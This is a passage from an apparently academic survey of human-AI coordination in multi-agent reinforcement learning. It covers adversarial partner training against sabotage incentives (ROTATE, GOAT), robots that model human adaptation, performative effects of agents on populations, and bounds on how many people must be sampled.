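A partner can satisfy this bound and still be useless for training. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anybody comes too close. An agent responds best by keeping its distance, so the robot's ceiling is high. Any agent that has not learned to do this triggers the stop, and then nobody can finish a dish. If training rewards the partner for regret measured over whole episodes, stopping raises the regret without changing the ceiling.

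The 2026 version of the paper defines sabotage as a property of the training objective. An objective encourages sabotage if the partner can score higher by becoming incompetent in situations that it reaches with the agent. If a robot learned to stop because its designers put safety first, its objective would not count as encouraging sabotage. Low returns with the agent are not a fault if some other player could still do well from the same position, because the partner is then following a convention that the agent has yet to learn.

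ROTATE removes most of the incentive by measuring regret and competence from the middle of episodes as well as from the start. Let $\mathrm{Regret}_s$ and $c_s$ be the regret and the ceiling for play from state *s* onwards. The partner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_{\text{agent}}}\big[\mathrm{Regret}_s+\lambda_1 c_s\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_{\text{BR}}}\big[\mathrm{Regret}_s+\lambda_2 c_s\big],$$

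where $p_{\text{agent}}$ covers the states it visits with the agent and $p_{\text{BR}}$ those it visits with its best response. Stopping for good now lowers $c_s$ in the states that follow, and the partner loses the bonus there.

A second theorem bounds the partner's average ceiling over the states it visits. With $\Lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, the bound is

$$\frac{\Lambda\, c_{\max}+2\,r_{\min}}{\Lambda+2},$$

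where $c_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are now also averages over visited states. With both weights at 4, as in two of the six tasks, this is 80% of the way from $r_{\min}$ to $c_{\max}$. An average can still hide a few ruined states, and both theorems assume that training finds the true maximum. It does not always: two of the 30 partners generated for one task stood idle and earned nothing.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an adversarial partner to be a best response to at least one possible player. In the paper's example, one of the partner's actions loses the team a point whatever the agent does. Ordinary adversarial training always ends with the partner choosing that action. No sensible player would choose it, so the rule forbids it, and the agent learns to mix its two actions evenly, which guarantees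 a score of 0.5.

Neither rule implies the other. A partner can be the best response to some player and still behave destructively in situations that player never reaches. The competence rule seems better suited to people, because a person who sometimes drops things is not a best response to anyone but still passes the competence test if *K* is low enough.

### The training loop

ROTATE repeats the following steps 20 or 30 times, depending on the task.

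1. Freeze the agent, and start a new partner and its best response from scratch.
2. Let the partner play whole episodes with the agent and with its best response. Also let the best response take over from states reached with the agent, and the agent from states reached with the best response.
3. Use these games to train the best response for return and the partner for the objective above.
4. Add the partner to a collection of all earlier ones, and train the agent for return with partners drawn from the collection with equal probability.

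In the last step, the agent maximises an average over the collection of partners that an adversary created, so the formal worst-case guarantee does not apply to it. Wang and colleagues avoid concentrating on the worst partner because some regret is impossible to remove, as in the first round of the two-object game, and the agent could get stuck on it. Without the collection, the agent can forget how to work with earlier partners, and its results were worse on five of the six tasks.

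### Six tasks and a sabotage game

The tasks were the five standard Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game in which two players must stand by each item of food and collect it together. The table shows average returns with the test partners and the percentage of food collected in the foraging game. "Minimax Return" uses a similar loop but trains partners to minimise the agent's return.

| Task | ROTATE | Minimax Return | CoMeDi | FCP |
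|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 19.0 | 85.8 | 77.9 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 145.2 | 129.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 168.3 | 181.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 111.6 | 78.3 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 103.5 | 83.1 |

ROTATE lost only in Asymmetric Advantages, to Minimax Return, which prepares an agent for the worst possible partner. In that kitchen each player can make soup alone, so even a hostile partner cannot reduce the return to zero, and the agent learns to manage without help. Minimax Return came last in the foraging game and Forced Coordination, where a player can achieve nothing alone.

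ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi, which also tries to prevent sabotage, was small in three tasks. Even ROTATE reached only 34% of the ceiling for its worst test partner in Cramped Room. When Wang and colleagues paired the agents with clones of human players in the five Overcooked kitchens, ROTATE had the highest average in only two. But it was more consistent than its rivals. Its lowest score was 61% of what the clones scored with each other, while CoMeDi fell to 43% in one kitchen and Minimax Return to 25% in another.

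In a separate game designed to provoke sabotage, two players choose for up to five rounds between two cooperative actions and a third that subtracts a point and ends the game. Partners trained on whole-episode regret chose the third action almost every time in over a third of the possible situations. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it in any situation. Adding a competence bonus to whole-episode regret was not enough to prevent sabotage, which still had an average probability of 0.21 at the largest weight tested. However, the same bonus recovered part of ROTATE's advantage on four of the six main tasks, so sabotage seems to be a smaller problem in the main tasks than in this game.

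More cooperative partners are not always better for training. The agent did best with moderate competence weights in three of the kitchens, but did better with higher weights in the other three tasks, so the designer has to tune the weights for each task.

### What caution costs

In the two-object game, the coin toss averages 1.5, compared with 1.7 for the average-maximising agent, and this gap grows as the minority shrinks. If 99% of people are A-pickers, starting with B earns 1.99 on average, so the coin toss gives up 0.49 per episode to do better with one person in a hundred.

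A designer can expect to beat the coin toss without knowing which group is larger, although defenders of the coin toss can reply that a wrong guess earns 1.3 instead of 1.7. If the designer expects a share *m* of people to be A-pickers, starting with B has an expected return of $1+m$, which beats the coin toss whenever *m* is above one half. Even a slight reason to think A-pickers are more common is therefore enough to favour starting with B. In that case, the coin toss is hard to defend as a way of raising the average, though it still treats people equally.

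The experiments do not establish how much this caution lowers returns in practice. Cautious agents often had higher average returns than their rivals, but those averages gave equal weight to each artificial partner. They do not measure the return with a typical person in a real population, where a few habits may be very common.

The guarantee also depends on who is on the list. Suppose some people alternate, picking A and then B or the reverse. The agent that tosses a coin and then adapts acts as if they will repeat their first pick, so it always fails in the second round and earns 0.5, below the guaranteed 1.5. The designer can add alternators to the list, but in the worst-case mix of partners the second pick is then independent of the first, and no agent can guarantee more than 1.0. The best cautious agent tosses a coin in both rounds and ignores what its partner does. Lengthening the list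 therefore covers more people but weakens the guarantee.

### Limiting the worst case

One answer is to restrict the set of distributions that nature can choose from. Kleine Buening and colleagues do this, and Villin and colleagues mention limiting the set to a small region around the designer's own estimate, though they did not test it. Suppose the estimate is 70% A-pickers and the designer is confident that the true share is between 60% and 80%. Starting with B then guarantees an average of at least 1.6, which is better than the coin toss. Tossing a coin is best only if the range includes an even split.

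The same approach deals with the alternators. If they make up at most 10% of people, the agent that tosses a coin and then adapts averages at least 1.4, so it can keep responding to its partner. However, the designer gives up the guarantee for each individual partner. In the first example, B-pickers are back to 1.0, because a guarantee over a narrow set of populations protects against errors in the estimated proportions but no longer protects each partner from a low score.

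GOAT limits which partners the adversary can choose, rather than their proportions. The adversary can pick any code *z* but cannot change the generative model, which learned from games between cooperative agents and should therefore produce few saboteurs. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate a partner's ceiling by pairing it with itself. This takes little compute but can fail where the players need different roles. An A-picker paired with another A-picker scores 0, so its estimated ceiling would be 0 even if a different partner could do well with it.

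Forty people played Overcooked with GOAT and five other agents. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% more than the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's, possibly because both were close to the highest achievable score. The comparison with GAMMA is informative because both methods used the same kind of generative model, trained on games from the same kind of artificial pool. GAMMA drew its partners at random, while GOAT searched for partners with whom its agent had the most left to learn.

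## The objection that people change their behaviour in response to the agent

The methods described so far assume that people's policies do not depend on which agent they meet. But Carroll and colleagues saw players learn to keep out of a self-play agent's way. If people adjust to an agent, they are not fixed draws from *D*, and the best agent for *D* may not be the best one for the people who use it.

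The objection is more serious when people adjust between episodes than when they adjust within one. The formulation can describe someone who steps aside after a collision, because that adjustment happens within an episode. But if someone comes back the next day already knowing which way the agent will go, they have adjusted between episodes, and *D* itself depends on the agent.

### Adjusting within an episode

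A partner who steps aside after a collision is following a policy, if policies may depend on the history. *D* then becomes a distribution over ways of adjusting to the agent, and the objective stays the same because $J(\pi^i,\pi^j)$ already includes the partner's responses. The objection therefore applies to the memoryless partners in many of these papers but not to the formulation.

Ignoring how people adjust to the agent can lower the return. Suppose the agent and its partner in the two-object game have just reached for the same object, and the partner switches after a clash with probability $\alpha$. The second round succeeds with probability $\alpha$ if the agent keeps to its object and $1-\alpha$ if it switches. An agent trained with people who have fixed habits ($\alpha=0$) always switches after a clash. If its new partner always gives way ($\alpha=1$), both switch and clash again,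 so the team scores 0 instead of the 1 it would have scored if the agent had kept to its object.

### Robots that find out whether a person will give way

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, model a person who remembers the last few steps. If the robot is following a different strategy, the person adopts it with probability $\alpha$, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise carries on as before. The robot treats $\alpha$ as a hidden type and estimates it during the task.

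In their test task, a person and a robot turn a table so that they can carry it through a door. The table moves only if both turn it the same way. The robot does better if it ends up facing the door, so it starts by turning the table in that direction. Suppose it gives equal probability to adaptabilities $\alpha$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and so expects the person to give way with probability 0.5. Each refusal multiplies the weight of each $\alpha$ by $1-\alpha$, so the expected probability falls to 0.25 after one refusal and 0.17 after two. Eventually insisting is no longer worth the delay, and the robot turns the table the person's way.

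Sixty-nine people did the task online, choosing rotations and watching videos of the result. Nikolaidis and colleagues excluded anybody who already preferred the robot's strategy. 57% of people adopted the strategy of the robot that estimated their adaptability, compared with 26% for a robot that learned their preference ($p=0.036$). A third robot never gave way, so everybody had to comply, but people trusted it less than the robot that estimated adaptability ($p=0.048$).

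In a pilot study, the robot assumed that people remember only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching plans at the same time. When people returned to their original plan, the robot mistook this for giving way. Assuming a three-step memory let the robot recognise these people as stubborn.

People can also adjust without copying the robot. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), a person and a robot clear a table three times. The robot cannot lift a full bottle, but the person doesn't know this. If the robot stays idle, the team scores 2. If it tries to take both bottles, it fails and the team scores 0, but a person who understands the failure will empty the bottle next time, and the team will score 4.

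The study assumed a 90% chance that a person learns from each failure. Trying both bottles every time then has an expected total of $0+3.6+3.96=7.56$ over three rounds, while staying idle earns 6. Over two rounds the totals would be 3.6 and 4, so failing on purpose is worthwhile only if there is a third round. In an experiment with sixty people, teams scored 42% to 52% more with a robot that planned this way than with one that assumed a single failure would teach people everything about it ($p<0.001$). The second robot began by taking only the nearer bottle and knocking over a bin. In one group, six of ten people did not infer from this that it could not lift the other bottle.

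Task reward alone may give a robot no reason to defer to a person. When someone steers a robot arm with a joystick, only the arm's movements change the world, so a robot that maximised task reward would ignore the joystick. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore penalises the robot for appearing to pursue a different goal from the person's. In a study with 51 people, teams did better with this robot than with one that simply followed the person's preference, and people still trusted it.

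### Reasoning about a partner who reasons

These models reduce a person's adjustment to one or two probabilities. A fuller model also includes what the person believes about the agent. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) calls this an interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. The agent keeps beliefs about an interactive state, which pairs the state of the world with a model of the partner. The model contains the partner's history and decision rule, and may contain the partner's beliefs, including those about the agent. After each step, the agent estimates what the partner observed and how the partner's beliefs changed as a result. It cannot see or alter those beliefs directly, but it can influence them through what it lets the partner observe.

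Beliefs about beliefs can continue without end, and then exact calculation is impossible. The usual remedy is to stop at a level *l*:

$$IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1},$$

where $M_{j,l-1}$ is the set of partner models one level down. A level-0 player treats the other player as noise. In the two-object game, a level-0 person picks A out of habit. A level-1 person assumes that the agent has a habit, and gives way after a clash. A level-2 agent foresees this and keeps to its object. Two level-1 players would both give way and clash again. Planning at level *l* with *M* models per level takes about as much work as solving $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, which are already hard.

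Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, replace this calculation with reinforcement learning. They start with level-0 partners that follow fixed policies and train level-1 partners to work with several of them. They then freeze the level-1 partners and train a level-2 agent with them. The agent's recurrent network summarises the history, so the agent never calculates nested beliefs. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks choose among three recipes. Each recipe needs an ingredient from each cook, so the cooks have to settle on the same recipe. The cooks play several episodes in a row and remember the earlier ones.

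The agent succeeded in 90% of episodes with eight adaptive partners it had not trained with, while the best of four earlier methods succeeded in 57.5%. A fuller study, *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of training from that of network design. The same network succeeded in 82% of episodes after nested training and 63% after training only with level-0 cooks. Five other designs also did better with nested training, and one rose from 35% to 92%. The choice of training partners therefore seems to explain most of the benefit. But the same procedure generated the test and training partners, using different random seeds, which favours nested training.

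The level-1 partners learned to wait and see which recipe the other cook would start, and they committed second in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent learned to commit first, which it did in 79.6% of episodes, and its partner usually followed. Agents trained only with level-0 cooks committed first less than half the time, so two cooks could end up waiting for each other.

Twenty-five people then played ten episodes with the nested agent and ten with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with the nested agent and 52.0% with PACE ($p=0.024$). The success rate also rose over the five episodes of a round with the nested agent but stayed flat with PACE.

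Biswas and colleagues also prove that nested training cannot produce private signals if the level-0 cooks use none. But they assume that a single policy can be a best response to every partner one level down, which is false even in the two-object game, where no first pick suits both A-pickers and B-pickers. Their experiment is better evidence. Agents trained together always succeeded with their training partners but succeeded in only 18.75% of episodes with others. The drops were much smaller with nested training.

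Nested training still uses the original objective. The level-2 agent maximises its average return over a fixed set of partners, drawn with equal probability, although these partners have memories and use them to adjust to the agent.

### Adaptive partners in the worst case

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no agent can learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner, so a designer cannot avoid choosing a distribution by building such an agent. In their proof, Alice and Bob repeat a game forever. Each picks one of *N* actions, and Alice scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Alice knows the rules but not Bob's strategy. Her regret is the average score she could have had by playing the best single action from the start, minus the average she gets.

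Alice would obviously fail with some partners who hold grudges. Suppose one possible Bob stops cooperating forever if she ever plays action 1, and another does so if she ever plays anything else. Her first move must offend one of them. The theorem therefore considers only forgiving partners: if Alice commits to an action for good, her long-run average approaches the same value whatever she did before. Even so, for every learning method and *N* of at least 3, there is a forgiving Bob with whom her regret is at least

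$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as we like. With ten actions, this is about 0.32.

The proof builds Bob to defeat Alice's particular method. If she eventually settles on one action, Bob picks at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he reliably matches only the action she was least likely to choose. If she never stops experimenting, Bob predicts how long she will try each action, picks at random for that long, and starts to match her only if she continues, which she almost never does. For methods that may do either, depending on chance, the proof combines the two constructions.

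People do not design their behaviour to defeat a learning algorithm, and no real partnership lasts forever. The theorem also allows strategies that no computer could carry out, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether it holds when those strategies are excluded. But a milder form of the problem is realistic. Someone who judges the agent by its whole record changes their mind more slowly as that record grows, so an agent that tests each approach for a fixed time may drop a good one just before the person responds.

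The theorem is about the worst partner, so an agent may still do well on average over a distribution of adaptive partners. If anything, the theorem shows that a designer has to assume something about how partners adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners reason only up to some level, and Biswas and colleagues present their method as a way to apply this assumption.

### A population that depends on the agent

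When people carry what they have learned into later episodes, the designer has to replace *D* with $D(\pi^i)$, the population that results from using the agent:

$$\max_{\pi^i}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^j\sim D(\pi^i)}\big[J(\pi^i,\pi^j)\big].$$

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study the same problem for predictive models in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

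In the two-object game, with 70% of people picking A, an adaptive agent earns 1.7 if it opens with B and 1.3 if it opens with A. If people who work with the A-opening agent learn to take B, until only 20% pick A, that agent earns $0.2\times1+0.8\times2=1.8$. A designer who assumes a fixed *D* misjudges agents that people can learn to work with, and would have rejected this one.

This comparison assumes that people learn nothing from the B-opening agent. If the agent taught enough B-pickers to take A that the share of A-pickers rose to 90%, it would earn 1.9. The designer therefore needs to know how people would respond to both agents.

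Repeatedly collecting new recordings and retraining, as Carroll and colleagues propose, might not produce the better agent. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model, and they show that a stable model need not be the best one. If the B-opening agent leaves the share of A-pickers at 70%, retraining produces that agent every time, and the designer never discovers that the other agent could reach 1.8.

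Retraining may also never settle on one opening. Suppose people imitate the agent's opening, so that 80% pick A after working with an agent that opens with A, and 20% pick A after working with one that opens with B. Each retraining then reverses the opening, and the designer expects 1.8 every time but gets 1.2.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and the data change little when the model changes slightly. A choice between two openings does not meet these conditions. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that suitably regularised retraining can converge even when the model strongly influences its data, provided that the data contain a stable signal. People's most persistent habits might be such a signal, but the result is about predictive models, not agents that act with people.

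Nikolaidis and colleagues tested how much people carry over from one encounter to the next. Forty-three people did the table-carrying task in two parts, and the robot reset its estimate of their adaptability before the second. In the first part 47% followed the robot's strategy, and in the second 53% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. All 43 had preferred the other strategy before they met the robot, so the first part had already changed what nearly half of them did, and the similar percentages are not good evidence for a fixed *D*. The proportion of people willing to give way was more stable, and a distribution over adaptive policies can include it.

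In another experiment, 58 people did the table task and then crossed a hallway, where they and the robot had to choose opposite sides. Of those who had held out at the table until the robot gave way, 79% held out again. One participant wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Some people may be stubborn in both tasks. But only 50% of those who had given way at the table did so again, about the same as the 48% who gave way in a separate study of the hallway task alone. If about half the group gave way at the table, as in the other experiments, then about 36% of the whole group gave way in the hallway, fewer than the 48% in the separate study. The robot's yielding may therefore have made people less accommodating, though the samples are too small to be sure. If so, the population depends on every robot that people have worked with, whereas Perdomo and colleagues assume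 that it depends only on the current model.

### Short encounters and scarce data

Defenders of a fixed *D* can reply that many people meet the agent too few times for this to matter. While people are still learning, the A-opening agent earns 0.4 less per episode than the B-opening one, and afterwards it earns 0.1 more. If people need five episodes to learn, the A-opening agent needs another twenty to make up the loss. Somebody who meets a delivery robot twice a year will not have that many encounters with it.

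If one person uses the agent for months, the designer can treat the whole period as one long episode. What the person learns between sessions then becomes part of a history-dependent policy, and *D* can stay fixed. This does not work when people learn from each other, or from an earlier version of the agent.

Another defence is that models of adaptation need data even scarcer than ordinary recordings. Two players with two actions each can produce over a million histories in ten rounds, and an adaptive person might respond differently to each. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, point out that the data needed for pure imitation therefore grows exponentially with the length of the interaction. To estimate $D(\pi^i)$ directly, the designer would also have to record people with each candidate agent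 once those people have got used to it. A poor guess can also cause problems, as it did when the table-clearing robot overestimated what people would learn.

Scarce data is a stronger argument against detailed models than against simple ones. The table-carrying robot used one unknown number with five possible values, and the nested agent trained without recordings of people, yet both did better with people than the alternatives that ignored adaptation. For an agent that the same people will use every day, it seems worth including at least a rough model of how they adjust, and comparing candidate agents after people have practised with each.

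Maximising return over $D(\pi^i)$ also rewards the agent for changing people's habits. In the example, half the population switches objects to suit the A-opening agent, and its return is 0.1 higher than the B-opening agent's. The return does not reflect the effort of switching or whether people wanted to switch. A designer who cares about this could add a penalty like the one in the joystick study, or keep *D* fixed so that the agent is not rewarded for changing what people do between episodes.

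## How many people must be sampled

A designer who keeps *D* fixed still has to learn about it from a limited number of people. In the two-object game, suppose the designer watches a few people, takes the majority in the sample for the majority in the population, and builds an agent that opens accordingly and then adapts. If 70% of people are A-pickers, a sample of five contains more B-pickers than A-pickers with probability

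$$\sum_{a=0}^{2}\binom{5}{a}\,0.7^{a}\,0.3^{5-a}\approx 0.16 .$$

With fifteen people, the probability of a wrong majority falls to 5%. The loss from a wrong majority is 0.4 per episode, so the average loss is about 0.07 with five people and 0.02 with fifteen. In a more evenly divided population, wrong majorities are more common but the loss from each is smaller. If only 55% of people are A-pickers, a sample of fifteen has the wrong majority 35% of the time, and the resulting loss is 0.1 per episode.

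Missing a type altogether is a worse error, and a sample of five people includes no B-picker 17% of the time. The probability that a sample of *n* people includes nobody from a group with population share *p* is $(1-p)^n$. A sample of 36 therefore misses a habit shared by one person in twenty 16% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing that habit at least once, the designer needs 59 people, or 299 for a habit shared by one person in a hundred.

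### Counting people instead of recordings

The *n* in these calculations is the number of people. Kang and colleagues have over 1,000 recordings from 36 people, which amount to 36 draws from *D*. The effective sample size may be even smaller, because the participants played in 18 pairs and each pair had an hour to get used to each other.

Suppose each of *n* people plays *m* games with an agent. Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation of the agent's expected return from person to person, and $\sigma_g$ the standard deviation from game to game with the same person. The standard error of the average return is

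$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{nm}} .$$

More games per person reduce only the second term. For example, an agent that opens with B in the two-object game and then adapts earns 2 with A-pickers and 1 with B-pickers, so $\sigma_p$ is 0.46 and $\sigma_g$ is zero. With 36 people, the standard error is 0.076 no matter how many games each person plays. A researcher who treated 1,000 of their games as independent draws would report 0.014 instead.

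Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, measured how misleading this mistake can be. Using 10,299 smartphone sensor records from 30 people, they trained a program to recognise six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. When they divided the records between training and testing at random, so that the same person's records could appear in both, the error was about 2%, even with only two people in the data. When they divided the records by person, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with thirty. With the random division, the program had partly learned to recognise individuals. They also reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found almost half had divided the data by record. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reports the same inflation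 of accuracy in another medical task.

Dividing by person, as Kang and colleagues do, avoids this error but not others. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that the method measures performance with new people only if the researchers recruited at random from the target population. It also warns that developers who test repeatedly on the same people gradually tune their programs to those people. A score on Moving Out therefore estimates how well an agent would work with other students, and it becomes less trustworthy as researchers test more methods on the same 36 students.

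Tests of finished agents have the same limits. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played six games each, one per method, in one of two kitchens. That makes 438 games, but only about 36 people per kitchen played with each method. The study also drew each agent at random from eight training runs, because a method can score well by chance from its random seed as well as from its human partners.

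### A guarantee for any population

How far can an average over a sample be from the average over *D*? Rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Let $J_D(\pi^i)$ be a policy's average return over the population and $\hat J(\pi^i)$ its average over *n* people drawn at random. If the designer chose the policy before drawing the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat J(\pi^i)-J_D(\pi^i)|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

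Usually the designer compares many policies on the sample and keeps the best, and the winner may simply suit the people who happened to take part. To allow for this, suppose there are *M* candidates and add up their chances of a large error. The probability that any candidate's average is off by *t* or more is at most $2Me^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for *t* gives an error that, with probability $1-\delta$, no candidate exceeds:

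$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The table shows *t* at 95% confidence.

| People sampled | 1 candidate | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With 36 people and 1,000 candidates, the error can be as large as 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chosen policy could fall short of the best candidate by twice that, if the sample overestimated the chosen policy and underestimated the best one. Considering a thousand times as many candidates raises the error only to 0.49, but halving the error takes four times as many people.

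These figures are pessimistic. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every population, including one in which the agent scores 1 with half the people and 0 with the rest. If the returns had a standard deviation of 0.1, 36 people would be enough to estimate one policy's average to within about 0.03. Adding up the chances of error also overstates the risk, because the estimates for similar policies tend to be wrong on the same samples. In the two-object game, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong majority to 67% with five people and 30% with fifteen, but the true chances are 16% and 5%. A designer who relied on the inequality would recruit 38 people to get the chance down to 5%, when fifteen are enough.

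The bound is too optimistic because it assumes that the designer can calculate the return with each sampled person exactly. In practice, a clone or a generative model stands in for the person, and its errors add to the sampling error.

### Each partner as a task

A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so *M* needs a replacement. One is available from research on meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on a sample of tasks and must do well on a new task from the same distribution. The results apply here because a partner with a fixed policy becomes part of the environment, so each person defines a separate task.

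Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, replace *M* with a covering number *N*, the smallest number of policies needed for every possible policy to be close to at least one of them. They prove that an agent can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return after training on a number of tasks proportional to $\log N/\varepsilon^2$, which has the same form as the bound above. For a suitably smooth network with *d* adjustable weights, $\log N$ is roughly *d*. Ignoring constants, a network with 100,000 weights would need ten million people to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Agents trained on far fewer partners do cooperate with new people, so the bound must leave out most of the reasons they succeed.

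The theorem also covers only memoryless agents. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) studies agents with memory and adds a penalty during training to stop the agent from overfitting the sampled tasks. Its bound generally grows exponentially with the length of the interaction, because the number of histories does. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) avoids this by estimating the distribution first and then finding the best agent for the estimate. Whether that works depends on how much an error in the estimate reduces the return, and on how many people must be sampled to make the error small.

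### The cost of a wrong prior

Let *f* be the true density of partners and $\hat f$ the estimate, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$. Over *T* steps, replacing one density with the other changes any policy's expected return by at most $r_{\max}T\lVert f-\hat f\rVert_1$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. The agent that is best for $\hat f$ can lose this amount twice, once because it does worse with real people than the estimate promised, and once because the estimate undervalued a better policy. Its total loss, as Rimon and colleagues show, is therefore at most

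$$2\,r_{\max}\,T\,\lVert f-\hat f\rVert_1 .$$

Suppose a designer in the two-object game believes that 40% of people are A-pickers when 70% are. The absolute differences between the believed and true shares of the two types add up to 0.6, so over ten rounds the bound on the loss is 12 points, more than the ten available. The actual loss is 0.4 points. The bound is much larger because it allows for an error that loses points in every round, whereas this agent knows its partner's type after the first.

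Many agents only approximate the best response to their beliefs. Thompson sampling, a common shortcut, draws one possibility from the agent's current beliefs at each step and acts as if it were true. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove that a wrong prior costs such an agent at most

$$2H^2\varepsilon B$$

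over *H* rounds. Here *B* is the largest difference between the average rewards of two actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the priors, the most by which they disagree about the probability of any event. One factor of *H* appears because every round gives the wrong prior another chance to change what the agent does. The other appears because a single change can affect the reward in every round. With rewards between 0 and 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 costs at most 2 points over ten rounds. Over a hundred rounds the bound is 200, twice the points available.

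Simchowitz and colleagues also construct problems with very many actions in which the loss does grow with the square of *H*. An agent that calculates the exact best response to its prior cannot lose that much, because the bound of Rimon and colleagues grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The exact agent can still be more sensitive to a wrong belief than Thompson sampling. In the two-object game, the wrong belief lowers the exact agent's return from 1.7 to 1.3. Thompson sampling, which opens sometimes with one object and sometimes with the other, drops only from 1.58 to 1.46, so it does better when the belief is wrong.

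The result extends to partially observable problems, which include playing with a partner of unknown type, but the paper warns that estimating the prior may be much harder there. Estimation can be hard even in simple problems. In one simulation, an agent chose among six options for ten rounds, and the values of some options were correlated. The performance of an agent that learned only each option's average value levelled off well below that of an agent that also learned the correlations. But the agent that learned the correlations needed about 5,000 sampled tasks to compete with one that knew the true prior. If each task were a person, that would be more than sixty times as many people as in the 2026 study.

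### Estimating the density

Rimon and colleagues estimate the density by placing a small bell curve on each sampled partner and averaging the curves. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- A list of *d* numbers, $\theta$, describes each partner completely. The possible lists fill a bounded region $\Theta$ with volume $|\Theta|$.
- The designer draws *n* partners independently, sees their lists, and knows what behaviour each list produces.
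- The density is bounded and has no sudden jumps: $|f(\theta)-f(\theta')|\le C_\alpha\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

If the bell curves have the right width, then with probability at least $1-1/n$ the agent that is best for the estimate loses at most

$$2\,r_{\max}\,T\,|\Theta|\,C_d\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

where $C_d$ depends on the dimension and on how smooth the density is. The sample size enters only through the last factor. For $\alpha=1$ its values are:

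| People sampled | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

If people differ along one dimension, increasing the sample from 36 people to 1,000 reduces the factor by more than half. If they differ along ten, halving the factor from its value at 36 takes more than half a million people. Fully describing a memoryless cook with six actions takes five numbers for every situation in the kitchen, so *d* runs into the thousands and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

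A second theorem covers populations that almost fit into fewer dimensions, for example because people who walk fast also chop fast. The designer first compresses the lists with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. The exponent then depends on the smaller dimension, but the bound gains a term for the variation lost in compression. Part of this term remains no matter how many people the designer samples, and it grows with the square of *T*.

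The smoothness assumption excludes the two-object population because its members all sit at one of two points. If there are finitely many types, *k*, the designer can count how many people belong to each. The bound is then roughly proportional to $r_{\max}T\sqrt{k/n}$ and does not depend on the dimension or on how rare the rarest type is.

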